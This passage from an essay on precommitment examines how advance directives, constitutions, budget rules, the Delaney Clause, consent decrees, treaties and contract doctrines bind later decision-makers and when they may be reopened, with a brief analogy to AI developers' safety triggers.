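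Dresser replied in 1995, in *Dworkin on Dementia*. She doubted that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposed, but that is a weak objection to following the wishes of someone who cared enough to sign a document about it. Her stronger point is that a healthy woman imagining dementia may expect misery and humiliation, and she can't revise her instructions after learning what living with it is like. Dresser also argued that the disease may change a person so much that her earlier self has no special authority over her, much as Parfit's young socialist may have had no right to give away an older man's land. Finally, she thought the state has its own reason to protect a conscious patient who still enjoys life.

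Part of this dispute depends on what Margo foresaw. If she had expected only suffering, her contentment is new evidence against a premise of her decision. If she had written that she wanted no treatment even if she seemed happy, her contentment is not new evidence, because she had already considered that possibility. Dworkin's argument is much stronger in the second case, though it doesn't resolve Dresser's doubts about identity.

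In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned where Dworkin drew the line, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, and not merely want them, after they have lost the ability to plan a life around their values. In her view, these people's present choices still have authority, and others should help them carry those choices out.

In 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled on the case of a woman who had asked in writing for euthanasia if dementia forced her into a nursing home, but had also written that she wanted it when she thought the time was right. In the nursing home, she sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too soon. Her doctor judged that she could no longer decide, put a sedative in her coffee and ended her life. The court held that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia.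 The ruling favours Dworkin's side, but the case also shows that a decision to end a patient's life can depend on ambiguous wording that the patient can no longer explain.

### Whether the later person is competent

Whether a patient can revoke a self-binding directive depends mostly on whether she is competent at the time, not on whether her new choice is better than her earlier one. In Washington, a person is incapacitated if she can't understand the proposed treatment, its alternatives and their serious risks and benefits, or can't communicate her understanding or her decision. A patient who can do both may refuse a drug that would obviously help her. If she can't, her refusal doesn't revoke the directive, even if a competent person might also have refused.

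The same test resolves the case where only Odysseus can see the rock. A competent patient who learns something new can change her mind without proving what she learned. If she lacks capacity, clinicians have to consider the new evidence for her. Washington law lets them depart from a directive when the treatment is unavailable, or when following the directive would breach accepted standards of care, break the law, or endanger someone in an emergency. If researchers discover that the drug Anna asked for causes liver failure, her doctors can refuse to give it, even if her own complaints about it are incoherent.

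Competence is harder to separate from correctness in practice. An assessor who thinks a refusal is foolish may take it as a sign that the patient doesn't understand. Hargrave's opposite findings within a year may reflect real changes in her condition, but that is difficult to tell from outside.

The capacity test also comes late for people who want treatment before they become severely ill. Anna might stop sleeping days before she loses capacity. Some advocates would enforce her directive from the first listed sign. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes proposals to enforce such contracts while the patient is most likely still competent. This would allow earlier treatment but also bind a competent woman who had changed her mind for good reasons. Most respondents in Gergel and colleagues' study seemed to assume that a directive would apply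 only once illness had impaired their decisions.

### A capacity test for a company

Company leaders, like a person in a manic episode, can be unfit to reopen a safety trigger. American corporate law already has a test of this kind. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judges normally leave a board's business decision alone if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting at which they saw no proper study of its value. The sale price was well above the market price, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty because they had not informed themselves.

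A capacity test for an AI developer could start with similar questions. Can the people who would reopen the trigger explain the test results, the safeguard they want to drop and what might happen without it? Have they heard directly from the staff who ran the tests? Will any of them make money if the model is released? The people who set the trigger could also list warning signs, as Anna did, such as a rival's launch or a funding round that depends on the new model. If one appeared, someone without a stake in the release would have to examine how the leaders were deciding, though the sign alone wouldn't prove they were unfit.

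The question about money may matter most. Anna's illness stops her from understanding her choice, whereas executives under commercial pressure may understand theirs and still want the wrong thing. The pressure may also never end. Anna's doctors can wait for her to recover, but a company whose rivals are always close might fail the test every time and need different people to make the decision.

AI governance would also have to reverse Washington's presumption of capacity. If Anna's assessors miss their deadline, she keeps control over her treatment, which protects her from doctors who delay. If a company regained the power to reopen its trigger whenever an assessment ran late, executives would have a reason to delay the assessment. The trigger should hold until somebody finds the decision-makers fit to reopen it.

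The law lets a competent patient refuse treatment largely because she bears most of the consequences. When she endangers others, clinicians can seek civil commitment whatever her directive says. Even a fit board could make a decision about a dangerous model that harms people outside the company, who may bear most of the harm without having agreed to the decision. A capacity test could establish who is fit to reopen the trigger, but whoever passed it would still need to show that the evidence justified reopening it.

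## Constitutions and budget rules that bind later governments

Anna, the teacher with bipolar disorder, wrote her own directive and can revoke it once she is well. By contrast, no living person ratified the original United States Constitution, and a simple majority of Americans cannot revoke it. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a two-century-old framework should have such power over people today. He answers that a constitution is a precommitment, a set of limits that a democratic community places on itself.

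### A people that binds itself

Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out Holmes's argument that people can't decide anything together until they settle how to decide. If the losing side could reopen the voting rules after every vote, no decision would last. Founders who make those rules hard to change take some options away from later generations but also enable them to act as a group. St. John, in *Passions and Constraint*, a review of a later book by Holmes, contrasts the view that limits on the majority exist to protect individual rights with Holmes's view that they help democracy itself to work.

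A more familiar argument compares the people to Ulysses. Legislators may pass a law in a panic that they would reject in calmer times, so the founders write down basic principles and let judges strike down laws that violate them. Elster's chapter on constitutions quotes an early version from Spinoza, who noted that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but did not let them repeal established laws. Spinoza's source was the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, in which the practice works badly. King Darius signs a decree against praying to anyone but himself, then discovers that his officials wanted it in order to trap Daniel, whom he trusts. He spends the day trying to save Daniel, but he cannot revoke the decree and has Daniel thrown to the lions.

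### The dead hand and the bound opponent

Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead had no right to govern the living, a complaint now known as the dead-hand objection. As *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* recounts, he held that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. He had calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any one time would be dead 19 years later.

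James Madison replied that laws that changed too easily would invite disorder, and that each generation tacitly assents to the constitution it inherits. But leaving a constitution unamended is weak evidence of assent when an amendment needs three quarters of the states, since people may put up with a rule only because they can't change it. Madison made a better practical point when he warned that property rights would lapse when the expiry date came, and that those who wanted to revive the old laws would fight those who wanted new ones (quoted in Posner and Vermeule 2002, *Legislative Entrenchment*). Jefferson's rule would also have been a pre-set trigger, forcing people to reopen everything every 19 years whether or not they had learned anything.

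Elster changed his mind about constitutions partly because of the historian Jens Arup Seip's criticism that nobody in politics tries to tie his own hands, only other people's. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He pointed out that even Ulysses constrained others, by stopping his rowers' ears. A party that expects to lose the next election has a reason to make its policies hard to repeal, and it can describe this as self-restraint.

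Kis replies that a group with a settled way of deciding can make decisions as a group, even when some members oppose them. Those decisions, including the limits the group sets on itself, belong to the whole community to the extent that the group treats all its members as equals. *Ulysses Rebound*, a doctoral dissertation, goes further and traces the objection about binding others to the assumption that people can be committed only by their own actions. It argues that commitment is often outside their control.

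These replies are more convincing for procedures than for policies. A party that entrenches a fair voting rule will live under it in opposition as well as in government, whereas entrenching its own tax rates mostly binds its opponents.

### Later majorities that disagree in good faith

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) objects that the comparison with Ulysses works only when a commitment guards against aberrations. Citizens who dispute what free speech requires are disagreeing about a hard question rather than succumbing to an aberration, and an earlier majority's view has no better claim to be the people's real opinion than a later one's. Even panic may not justify strong constraints. According to Kis, Waldron thinks outbreaks of hysteria pass quickly, so a compulsory delay before the vote would deal with them and leave the final decision with the majority.

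Kis accepts that the disagreement is sincere but thinks precommitment can still be justified if one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions, and if people can tell this without first agreeing on which decisions are correct. This justification doesn't require founders to believe that later citizens will reason badly.

His example is the choice between an elected assembly and frequent referendums. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. If 101 voters each have a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time, and with 1,001 voters, almost always. This supports referendums only if voters meet both conditions. A single vote among millions almost never decides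 the result, so voters have little reason to study the question, and what they don't know may mislead them all in the same direction. If each of the 101 has only a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Representatives have staff, time and a real chance of affecting the result.

*Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review of Waldron's earlier book, describes his reply that people also disagree about how to reason properly about rights. Telling them to give the decision to whoever is most likely to get it right therefore settles nothing, because they will dispute who that is. This argument is hard to answer where rights are concerned, but it has less force against a trigger with a measurable condition, since people who disagree about whether deficits matter can still agree on how large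 the deficit is.

Waldron also points out that Ulysses gave his crew exact orders, whereas judges have to interpret phrases as vague as "equal protection". Kis answers that elected representatives don't follow exact orders from voters either, and Waldron has no objection to them. Waluchow (2005), in *Constitutions as Living Trees*, treats the vagueness as an advantage. He argues that courts should develop the meaning of a charter of rights case by case, as they develop the common law, so that the charter never holds people to one fixed understanding.

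That lets judges reopen the commitment as circumstances change. Canada also lets legislators do so. Under section 33 of its constitution, Parliament or a province can pass a law that it acknowledges infringes certain rights, or that contradicts a court's reading of them, but it has to renew the law every five years. A legislature that uses this clause therefore has to do so openly and defend the decision again when it renews the law.

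### Whether one legislature may bind the next

An old rule of American constitutional law bars a legislature from binding its successors without amending the constitution. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), for example, the Supreme Court held that a later Ohio legislature could move a county seat from the town of Canfield, even though an earlier statute had "permanently established" it there.

Posner and Vermeule want to discard the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. In their example of an entrenching statute, provision P bans bicycles from the park, and provision R requires a two-thirds majority to repeal P. A later majority could repeal R first, so R also requires a two-thirds majority for its own repeal. They find this no more objectionable than other devices that shape what later legislatures can do, such as laws with an expiry date. Entrenchment can also be useful.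 For example, lenders may charge a government less interest if a future government could repudiate the debt only by a supermajority.

Posner and Vermeule concede that a determined majority could evade the bicycle ban without repealing it. It could declare that two-wheelers built after 1900 are "shmicycles", fine police officers who ticket cyclists, or close the park and reopen it as a recreational area. They think this is no worse than the evasion that courts deal with in tax law. But they take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes, and if no one enforced them, the later majority would decide for itself whether it had evaded the ban.

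Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, defend the old rule. They argue that the founders adopted it from English and American practice, and that abandoning it would let Congress in effect amend the Constitution by majority vote. They also propose that entrenchment is desirable only if a rule that takes a supermajority to repeal normally took the same supermajority to enact. This largely answers Seip's complaint, because a bare majority could no longer pass a rule that its opponents would need a supermajority to repeal, but it does not help people who weren't born when the vote took place.

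### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

In 1985 the American federal deficit was about $212 billion. That December Congress passed a law, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its Senate sponsors, that set a limit on the deficit, falling each year to zero in 1991. In most years, if the forecast deficit was more than $10 billion over the limit, automatic cuts would remove the excess, half from defence and half from other programmes. The cuts spared Social Security, interest on the debt and several programmes for the poor. A declared war would suspend them, and Congress could vote to suspend them in a recession.

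Congress could repeal the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 by an ordinary majority, but it had made repeal more awkward by letting an official outside Congress decide how large the spending cuts had to be. Posner and Vermeule call this weak entrenchment. The official was the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that an officer whom Congress could remove could not exercise this executive power. Under the law's fallback, the cuts needed a new vote in Congress and the president's signature, so they were no longer automatic.

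In 1987 Congress restored the automatic cuts by letting the president's budget office decide when they applied. It also raised the deficit limits and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 ($ billion) | Limit set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
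| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |
| 1992 | | 28 | 290 |
| 1993 | | 0 | 255 |

The actual deficit exceeded the limit in every year, but the test depended on a forecast made around the start of the year. If the deficit grew afterwards, nobody had to act. For 1990 the budget office forecast a deficit of about $116 billion, and the actual figure was $221 billion. The rescue of failed savings banks and a slowing economy account for part of the error, but the forecasters also worked for the president, who would have had to order cuts if the forecast had failed the test. Congress got around the test too, by moving a military payday a few days earlier, into a fiscal year that had already passed.

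By the autumn of 1990, obeying the law would have meant cutting more than $80 billion in a single year, which neither party was willing to do. Congress replaced the deficit limits with caps on annual spending and a requirement to pay for new benefits and tax cuts. These rules held legislators responsible for their own votes rather than for the state of the economy, and they lasted longer. But they had an escape clause for emergencies, and in 1999, with the budget in surplus, Congress used it to pay for the national census, even though the Constitution has required one every ten years since 1790.

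The 1985 law may have helped reduce the deficit, which fell from about 5 percent of national income in 1985 to under 3 percent in 1989. But the economy was also growing, and nobody can say how much the limits contributed.

### The penalty that nobody was supposed to want

In the summer of 2011, Republicans in Congress refused to raise the government's borrowing limit without spending cuts. The Budget Control Act, which ended the standoff, capped annual spending and required a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to find at least $1.2 trillion in further savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts totalling the same amount would begin in January 2013, divided equally between defence and other programmes. The cuts were a threat in Schelling's sense, since Republicans were meant to dread the half that fell on defence and Democrats the other half.

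The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress postponed the cuts by two months and made them smaller, but on 1 March 2013 President Obama ordered reductions of about $85 billion for the rest of the fiscal year. The order cut most defence programmes by roughly 8 percent and most annually funded domestic ones by roughly 5 percent.

The threat failed because each party disliked the alternative even more. Republicans would have had to accept higher taxes, and Democrats would have had to accept cuts to pensions and health care. Neither party could cancel the penalty alone, because that required both houses and the president, so it took effect by default.

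It did not last in its original form. When unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights that April, Congress found the money within a week. The Head Start preschool programme, which dropped about 57,000 children because of the cuts, received no such relief that year. Congress then raised the spending caps four times, by about $63 billion for 2014 and 2015, $80 billion for 2016 and 2017, nearly $300 billion for 2018 and 2019, and about $320 billion for 2020 and 2021, after which the caps expired. Each deal combined more defence spending for Republicans with more domestic spending for Democrats. Annually approved spending did fall at first, from about $1.35 trillion in 2011 to $1.18 trillion in 2014, though part of that came from winding down the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

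### Germany's debt brake

Germany added a debt brake to its constitution in 2009. It limits the federal government's borrowing, adjusted for the business cycle, to 0.35 percent of national income, or about €14 billion in 2023. Changing the rule requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament, the same majority that adopted it, so it meets Rappaport and McGinnis's test.

The escape clause is easier to use. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can lift the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is beyond the state's control and seriously harms its finances, but they must also adopt a repayment plan. A governing coalition normally has that majority. The Bundestag used the clause for 2020, when the pandemic began, and for 2021 and 2022. Federal borrowing reached about €130 billion in 2020 and €215 billion in 2021.

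The government had not needed all the borrowing that the Bundestag approved for 2021. Early in 2022 a new coalition moved €60 billion of the unused permission into a climate fund, to spend in later years. It argued that public investment would help the economy recover from the pandemic. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a law, and 197 Christian Democrats did so.

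In November 2023 the court declared the transfer void. It left parliament some freedom to judge what an emergency required, but parliament had to explain how the borrowing would help overcome the emergency, and in more detail as the crisis receded. The coalition had not explained this well enough. It had also saved emergency borrowing for use in ordinary years and amended the 2021 budget after the year had ended. The government froze much of its spending, then in December had the Bundestag declare an emergency for 2023 as well. The coalition broke up in November 2024, when the finance minister refused to suspend the brake again to pay for aid to Ukraine.

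Germany's Christian Democrats campaigned on keeping the debt brake, won the election of February 2025, and within weeks were negotiating to loosen it. The amendment of March 2025 exempted spending on defence and some related purposes above 1 percent of national income, created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate measures outside the limit, and allowed the states to borrow small amounts. The outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment in its last days because parties that opposed all or large parts of the plan would have had enough seats in the new Bundestag to block it. The Constitutional Court refused to stop the vote. A commission began work on further changes to the debt brake that September. For 2026, the Bundestag approved about €98 billion of new borrowing in the main budget and more than €180 billion including the special funds.

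### What keeps a trigger in force

Germany's rule constrained its government for longer than either American rule did, partly because of the two-thirds requirement and partly because somebody with access to a court stood to gain from enforcing it. An outside enforcer is of little use if everyone who can call on it benefits from not doing so. The Christian Democrats sued while they were in opposition, then loosened the rule once they expected to govern. When American politicians relaxed their limits, both parties usually got something from the deal, so those who could have resisted had little reason to.

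Whether a budget rule binds also depends on how visible it is when a government escapes it. American legislators had to vote publicly to postpone the balanced budget from 1991 to 1993, but officials could achieve much the same effect with an optimistic forecast, and nobody could be sure it was wrong until the year was over. The German court closed off a similarly quiet route. After its ruling, a government that wanted to borrow more had to declare an emergency and defend it, or win enough opposition votes to amend the constitution. The harm done by enforcing a trigger also has to be noticed before anyone will relieve it, and the people noticed first may not be those who suffer most, as in 2013, when travellers were noticed before preschool children.

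A rule can last a long time without being right. Many economists had argued for years that the debt brake was starving Germany of public investment, but the court had to decide only whether parliament had met the conditions of the escape clause, not whether the limit was too low. Changing the limit took a two-thirds majority, which loosened it in March 2025, only partly in response to new evidence. American support for Europe's defence had come to look much less certain in the weeks around the election, which was a good reason to reconsider military spending. The decay of bridges and railways was already well known, but the party that had defended the limit now needed money to govern.

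## How law reopens a commitment when circumstances change

The German judges enforced the debt brake without asking whether its limit was too low. A limit wouldn't constrain people if they could ignore it whenever it seemed mistaken. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer built a theory of rules on this point in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). In his example, a restaurant owner bans dogs after a customer's dog annoys other diners. The ban is a generalisation, so it keeps out a quiet dog that would bother nobody and lets in a screaming child. A waiter who admits every quiet dog may be serving the owner's purpose, but he isn't applying her rule. On Schauer's account, people have a rule only if they sometimes follow the generalisation even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose.

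Schauer thought a rule's bad results could be worth accepting if the people applying it would make worse mistakes by judging each case. A waiter enforcing a ban on dogs, for example, may be a poor judge of which dogs to let in, or may be swayed by tips from their owners.

The owner could instead have posted a standard, such as "no animals that disturb other guests", and left the waiter to decide what it required. Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, argued in 1992 that the choice depends largely on frequency, with rules suiting situations that recur often and standards suiting rare and varied ones. Suppose a rule listing how to dispose of each chemical costs 100 to write and 1 to apply, while a standard requiring "safe disposal" costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall once there are more than 30 cases.

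By that reasoning, a trigger for a rare event should usually be a standard. But people set triggers mainly because whoever interprets a standard later may be under pressure, and a comparison of costs leaves that out. Still, standards have another advantage, because they can take account of new knowledge without anyone reopening the commitment. What counts as safe disposal can change as chemists learn more, whereas a rule reflects only what its authors knew when they wrote it.

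### The Delaney Clause

American food law uses both a standard and a rule. Under the standard, a manufacturer may use an additive only if the evidence establishes a reasonable certainty of no harm. In 1958 Congress added the rule, named after Congressman James Delaney, that nobody may treat an additive as safe once the government finds that it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a similar clause for colour additives in 1960. The FDA decides whether an additive causes cancer, but it can't choose how to respond if it does.

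Saccharin was the first major test. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats whose diet was 5 percent saccharin, and the FDA proposed a ban. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener sold legally in the United States, and diabetics and dieters protested. That November Congress barred the FDA from acting for 18 months and required a warning label instead. Congress kept renewing the moratorium for more than two decades.

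Later research traced the tumours to crystals that form in rats' urine at high doses and irritate the bladder, a process that researchers don't expect in people. In 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress dropped the warning label. Congress had reached the right answer in 1977 without this evidence. It had received many angry letters, and it had a respectable argument that losing the only artificial sweetener might harm diabetics, a risk the clause didn't allow FDA to consider.

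The clause covered some pesticides too. ELR's summary of *Les v. Reilly* (1992) recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed residues of four pesticides in food when there was no evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 the EPA found that they did, but it kept the permissions because it considered the risk negligible. A federal appeals court ruled that the clause did not allow this exception. Another court had already rejected the same argument in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a case about dyes in cosmetics, although the FDA had estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of the dyes at no more than one in 19 billion.

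For pesticides, the rule could make food more dangerous. EPA weighed risks against benefits for residues on raw crops, but the clause applied when residues became concentrated in processed food. The clause could keep out a new pesticide that posed a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using an older, more harmful one, a result the National Research Council called the Delaney paradox in 1987. In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause without a dissenting vote in either house. The new law required a reasonable certainty of no harm for all pesticide residues and a review of each pesticide every 15 years.

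### Red No. 3

Congress left the clause in place for dyes, including Red No. 3, which colours some sweets and cherries. Two long-term studies published in 1987 found thyroid tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of it. In 1990 FDA let the dye's provisional listing for cosmetics lapse because of these tumours, but left its permanent listing for food in force. A 2022 petition led by CSPI, a consumer group, finally made FDA ban the dye in food. In *FDA moves to eliminate carcinogenic Red 3 from foods*, CSPI complains that the ban came more than 30 years after FDA had decided that the dye caused cancer.

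In its order *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), FDA agreed with the dye's defenders on most points. The dye appears to cause tumours by raising a thyroid-stimulating hormone, and rodents are much more sensitive than people to changes in that hormone. Studies in people had not shown a consistent effect on the hormone, and tests on female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs had found no cancer. FDA estimated the highest human exposure at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while male rats showed no relevant hormonal effects at 35.8, about 140 times as much. It concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard, but revoked its authorisation as a matter of law.

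Some commenters objected that scientists understood the tumours much better than they had in 1990. FDA replied that the newer research still supported the only finding that mattered, which was that high doses cause cancer in male rats. It added that no number of negative studies could overturn that finding. The agency also refused to convene an advisory committee because it saw no genuine scientific dispute about the finding.

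FDA's public statements were less careful than its order. In its announcement, FDA (2025) said that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats "does not occur in humans". The order describes the tumours as "of limited relevance to humans" and adds that nobody has determined the exact mechanism. The difference would matter if Congress exempted chemicals whose cancer-causing mechanism is confined to animals, because manufacturers would then have to prove that the mechanism does not occur in humans.

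One company, Micro-Tracers, objected to the order because it uses the dye to check that medicated animal feed is properly mixed. The objection automatically suspended the ban until FDA rejected it, according to *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations*, a law firm's post on The Daily Intake. FDA replied that its decision did not depend on whether any particular use was safe. The authorisation ends on 15 January 2027 for food and a year later for swallowed medicines.

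Even a rule this strict leaves room for argument about what it covers. In November 2026, FDA used the clause to revoke permission for methylene chloride, a solvent, in inks for marking fruit and vegetables. National Law Review's *FDA Revokes Authorizations of Substances for Use in Color Additive Production* (2026) reports that FDA refused to apply the clause to residues of the solvent left from making food dyes, because it classed them as impurities, not additives. FDA still withdrew permission for using the solvent to make dyes after an industry group showed that manufacturers had abandoned the practice. Zimmerman's *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production* (2026) reports that consumer groups complained about the distinction because they think such technicalities could still let carcinogens into food.

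### Whether the clause is a good rule

When Congress extended the Delaney clause to dyes, the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, testified that nobody could say how small a dose of a carcinogen would be harmless. Scientists know more now, but they still can't test suspected carcinogens on people, so they have to rely on animals. A manufacturer can nearly always suggest a reason why the rats in a study were unusual, and settling the matter for saccharin took more than 20 years. The clause spares the FDA that argument, and the public loses little when a dye is banned, because food can be another colour.

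Critics reply that the clause doesn't let FDA weigh a tiny risk of cancer against a benefit, or against the risks of whatever people will eat instead. Chemists can also detect far smaller traces than they could in 1958, so a rule that applies regardless of quantity now applies to many more cases. And the clause gives one sound positive study in one sex of one species more weight than all the negative studies put together.

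The argument for the clause is strong for dyes but weak for anything people would miss. Congress has roughly followed this distinction, intervening for the sweetener and the pesticides but not for the dyes. In this respect the clause resembles Lohmann's central banker, who has his way until the damage is large enough to make overruling him worthwhile. Congress was somewhat slower than this comparison implies, taking nine years to fix the paradox after it was named. The history of Red No. 3 also shows that a mandatory response isn't worth much without a deadline.

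### A jail in Boston

The Delaney Clause contains no procedure for reopening it, so its critics have to persuade Congress to amend it. When people have made a commitment to each other, one of them can often ask a court to change it.

Inmates awaiting trial in Boston sued in 1971 over conditions in a jail built in 1848, and a judge found the conditions unconstitutional. In 1979 the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and enforces as its own order. The decree called for the county to build a new jail with 309 single cells. Planners expected the number of male prisoners to fall from 245 to 226. The number rose instead, and in 1985 the judge allowed a larger jail, still with one person to a cell. In 1989, before the new jail opened, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells.

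The judge refused. He applied a test from a 1932 case about meat-packing companies, under which only a "grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions would justify a change. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was too strict for decrees that reform public institutions, which may last for decades and affect people who had no part in the lawsuit. It set out a more flexible test:

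1. The party asking must prove a significant change in the facts or the law. It may show, for example, that the change makes compliance much more onerous, or that enforcing the decree would now harm the public. Finding the decree inconvenient is not enough.
2. If that party actually anticipated the change when it agreed to the decree, it has a heavy burden. It must convince the court that it agreed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply and should still be released.
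3. The modification must be suitably tailored to the change. The court may not use the occasion to cut the decree down to the constitutional minimum.

The Court also considered whether a mistake about the law could justify changing the decree. A week after the parties signed it, the Court had ruled in another case that putting two detainees in a cell is not always unconstitutional. That ruling did not automatically release the county, because otherwise every clarification of the law would reopen old settlements. But if both sides had agreed to single cells because they wrongly believed the Constitution required them, that mistake could justify modifying the decree.

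*Horne v. Flores* (2009) concerned a commitment whose purpose might have been achieved by other means. A court had found that Arizona was failing pupils who were learning English, and had ordered the state to fund their teaching adequately. Years later, the lower courts were still asking whether the state had provided enough money. The U.S. Supreme Court, by five votes to four, told them to ask instead whether better teaching methods and management had put the state in compliance with the law. It warned that officials sometimes welcome an order that goes further than the law requires, perhaps because it secures money for their programmes, and that their successors are then bound by it. Seip made a similar complaint about constitutions, that politicians use them to bind only other people.

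### A dam on the Danube

A state can rarely escape a treaty by pointing to changed circumstances. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows it only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change would radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state can't use the article if the treaty fixes a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change.

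In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, with one power station at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and another at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in 1989 amid protests about the danger to wildlife and drinking water. Czechoslovakia went ahead with its own substitute scheme and diverted much of the river in 1992. Hungary had by then declared the treaty terminated. It argued, among other things, that people knew far more about environmental damage than they had in 1977 and that environmental law had developed too.

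The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the treaty was still in force. It did not consider the new environmental knowledge completely unforeseen, because the treaty already required both states to protect nature and water quality, in terms general enough to cover later discoveries. Hungary had also pleaded necessity. The Court accepted that Hungary's environmental concerns were an essential interest, but found that the dangers had been too uncertain and distant in 1989 to justify abandoning the work.

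The Court still gave Hungary's evidence some weight. It told both states to apply current environmental standards and to look afresh at how the Gabčíkovo plant affected the river, including how much water should return to the old riverbed. It also ruled that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by operating its substitute scheme. Because the treaty allowed new knowledge to be taken into account, the Court could reopen how the parties carried out their commitment without releasing either of them from it. It left the details for the two governments to negotiate, and twenty years later they still had no final agreement.

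### Contracts that have become too hard to keep

Under the doctrine of frustration, English law ends a contract when a later event makes performance impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a music hall burned down before the concerts it had been hired for, and the court released both sides from the contract. Ordinary misfortune isn't enough, and in 1956 the House of Lords refused relief to a builder who had agreed to build 78 houses in eight months and took 22 months, mostly because of a shortage of workers. Judges can't rewrite the bargain, so they must either enforce it as it stands or end it.

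A party also can't rely on a frustrating event that it brought about. In a Canadian case that the Privy Council decided in 1935, a company operating five trawlers needed a licence for each but received only three. It gave them to boats other than the *St Cuthbert*, which it had chartered, and claimed that the charter was frustrated. The government had limited the number of licences, but the company had chosen which boats received them, so it still had to pay for the charter.

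German law gives judges more choice. Its courts developed the doctrine in the 1920s, when inflation had left lenders with worthless repayments, and parliament wrote it into section 313 of the Civil Code in 2002. Someone can demand an adjustment if:

- the circumstances on which the contract was based have changed significantly since the parties made it;
- they would not have made it, or would have made it on different terms, if they had foreseen the change; and
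- it would be unreasonable to hold this party to the original terms, considering in particular which side had taken on the risk.

The court ends the contract only if adjusting it is impossible or imposing the adjustment would be unreasonable. The section also treats the discovery that a shared assumption was false from the start as a change in circumstances. This matters for scientific evidence, which usually reveals something that was true all along, such as how sensitive male rats already were to thyroid hormones in 1990.

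The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international contracts, use the term "hardship" for events that fundamentally upset the balance of a contract, including events that the disadvantaged party only learns about afterwards. That party may ask to renegotiate, but the request doesn't entitle it to stop performing. For Micro-Tracers, by contrast, objecting was enough to suspend the ban. If asking to reopen a trigger suspends it, people have a reason to ask even when their case is hopeless.

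### Four conditions for reopening

These doctrines come from different kinds of dispute, but they raise the same four questions: whether the parties foresaw the change, whether the party asking for relief caused it, who has to prove the case, and how much relief is available.

| | Consent decree after *Rufo* | Treaty under Article 62 | English frustration | German section 313 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
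| If the parties foresaw the change | Heavy burden | No relief | Usually no relief | Usually no relief |
| If the party asking caused it | No automatic bar | No relief if it broke an obligation | No relief | Usually no relief |
| Who must prove the case | Party asking | Party asking | Party asking, but the other side must prove fault | Party asking |
| Relief | Tailored modification | Suspension, withdrawal or termination | Contract ends | Adjustment first |

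A reasonable general rule would let a party reopen a commitment if the change was unforeseen, the party did not cause it, the party can prove its case, and the relief goes no further than the change requires. Article 62 and frustration fit the last condition poorly because they mostly either release the parties or leave them bound. Each of the four conditions can also give an awkward result.

**The change was not foreseen.** In 1984 the Boston jail averaged 320 men, far above the 236 forecast in 1979. Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Rufo*, thought any prudent official would have expected further growth when the decree was revised the next year. The majority asked whether the officials had actually anticipated it, and noted that both sides had received daily figures and nobody had shown alarm. Under the majority's test, officials who ignore their own data have a better chance of getting a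 decree modified than officials who study the data and record their concerns. Stevens's test removes that advantage, but a judge who already knows what happened may find almost anything foreseeable.

A sensible treaty clause about protecting nature weakened Hungary's later claim that its evidence was new. It would be fairer to ask whether the people making the commitment considered this particular possibility and chose the response anyway, because a general remark that more will be learned does not show what they wanted to happen when it was. Margo, for example, might have written in an advance directive that she wanted no treatment even if she seemed happy.

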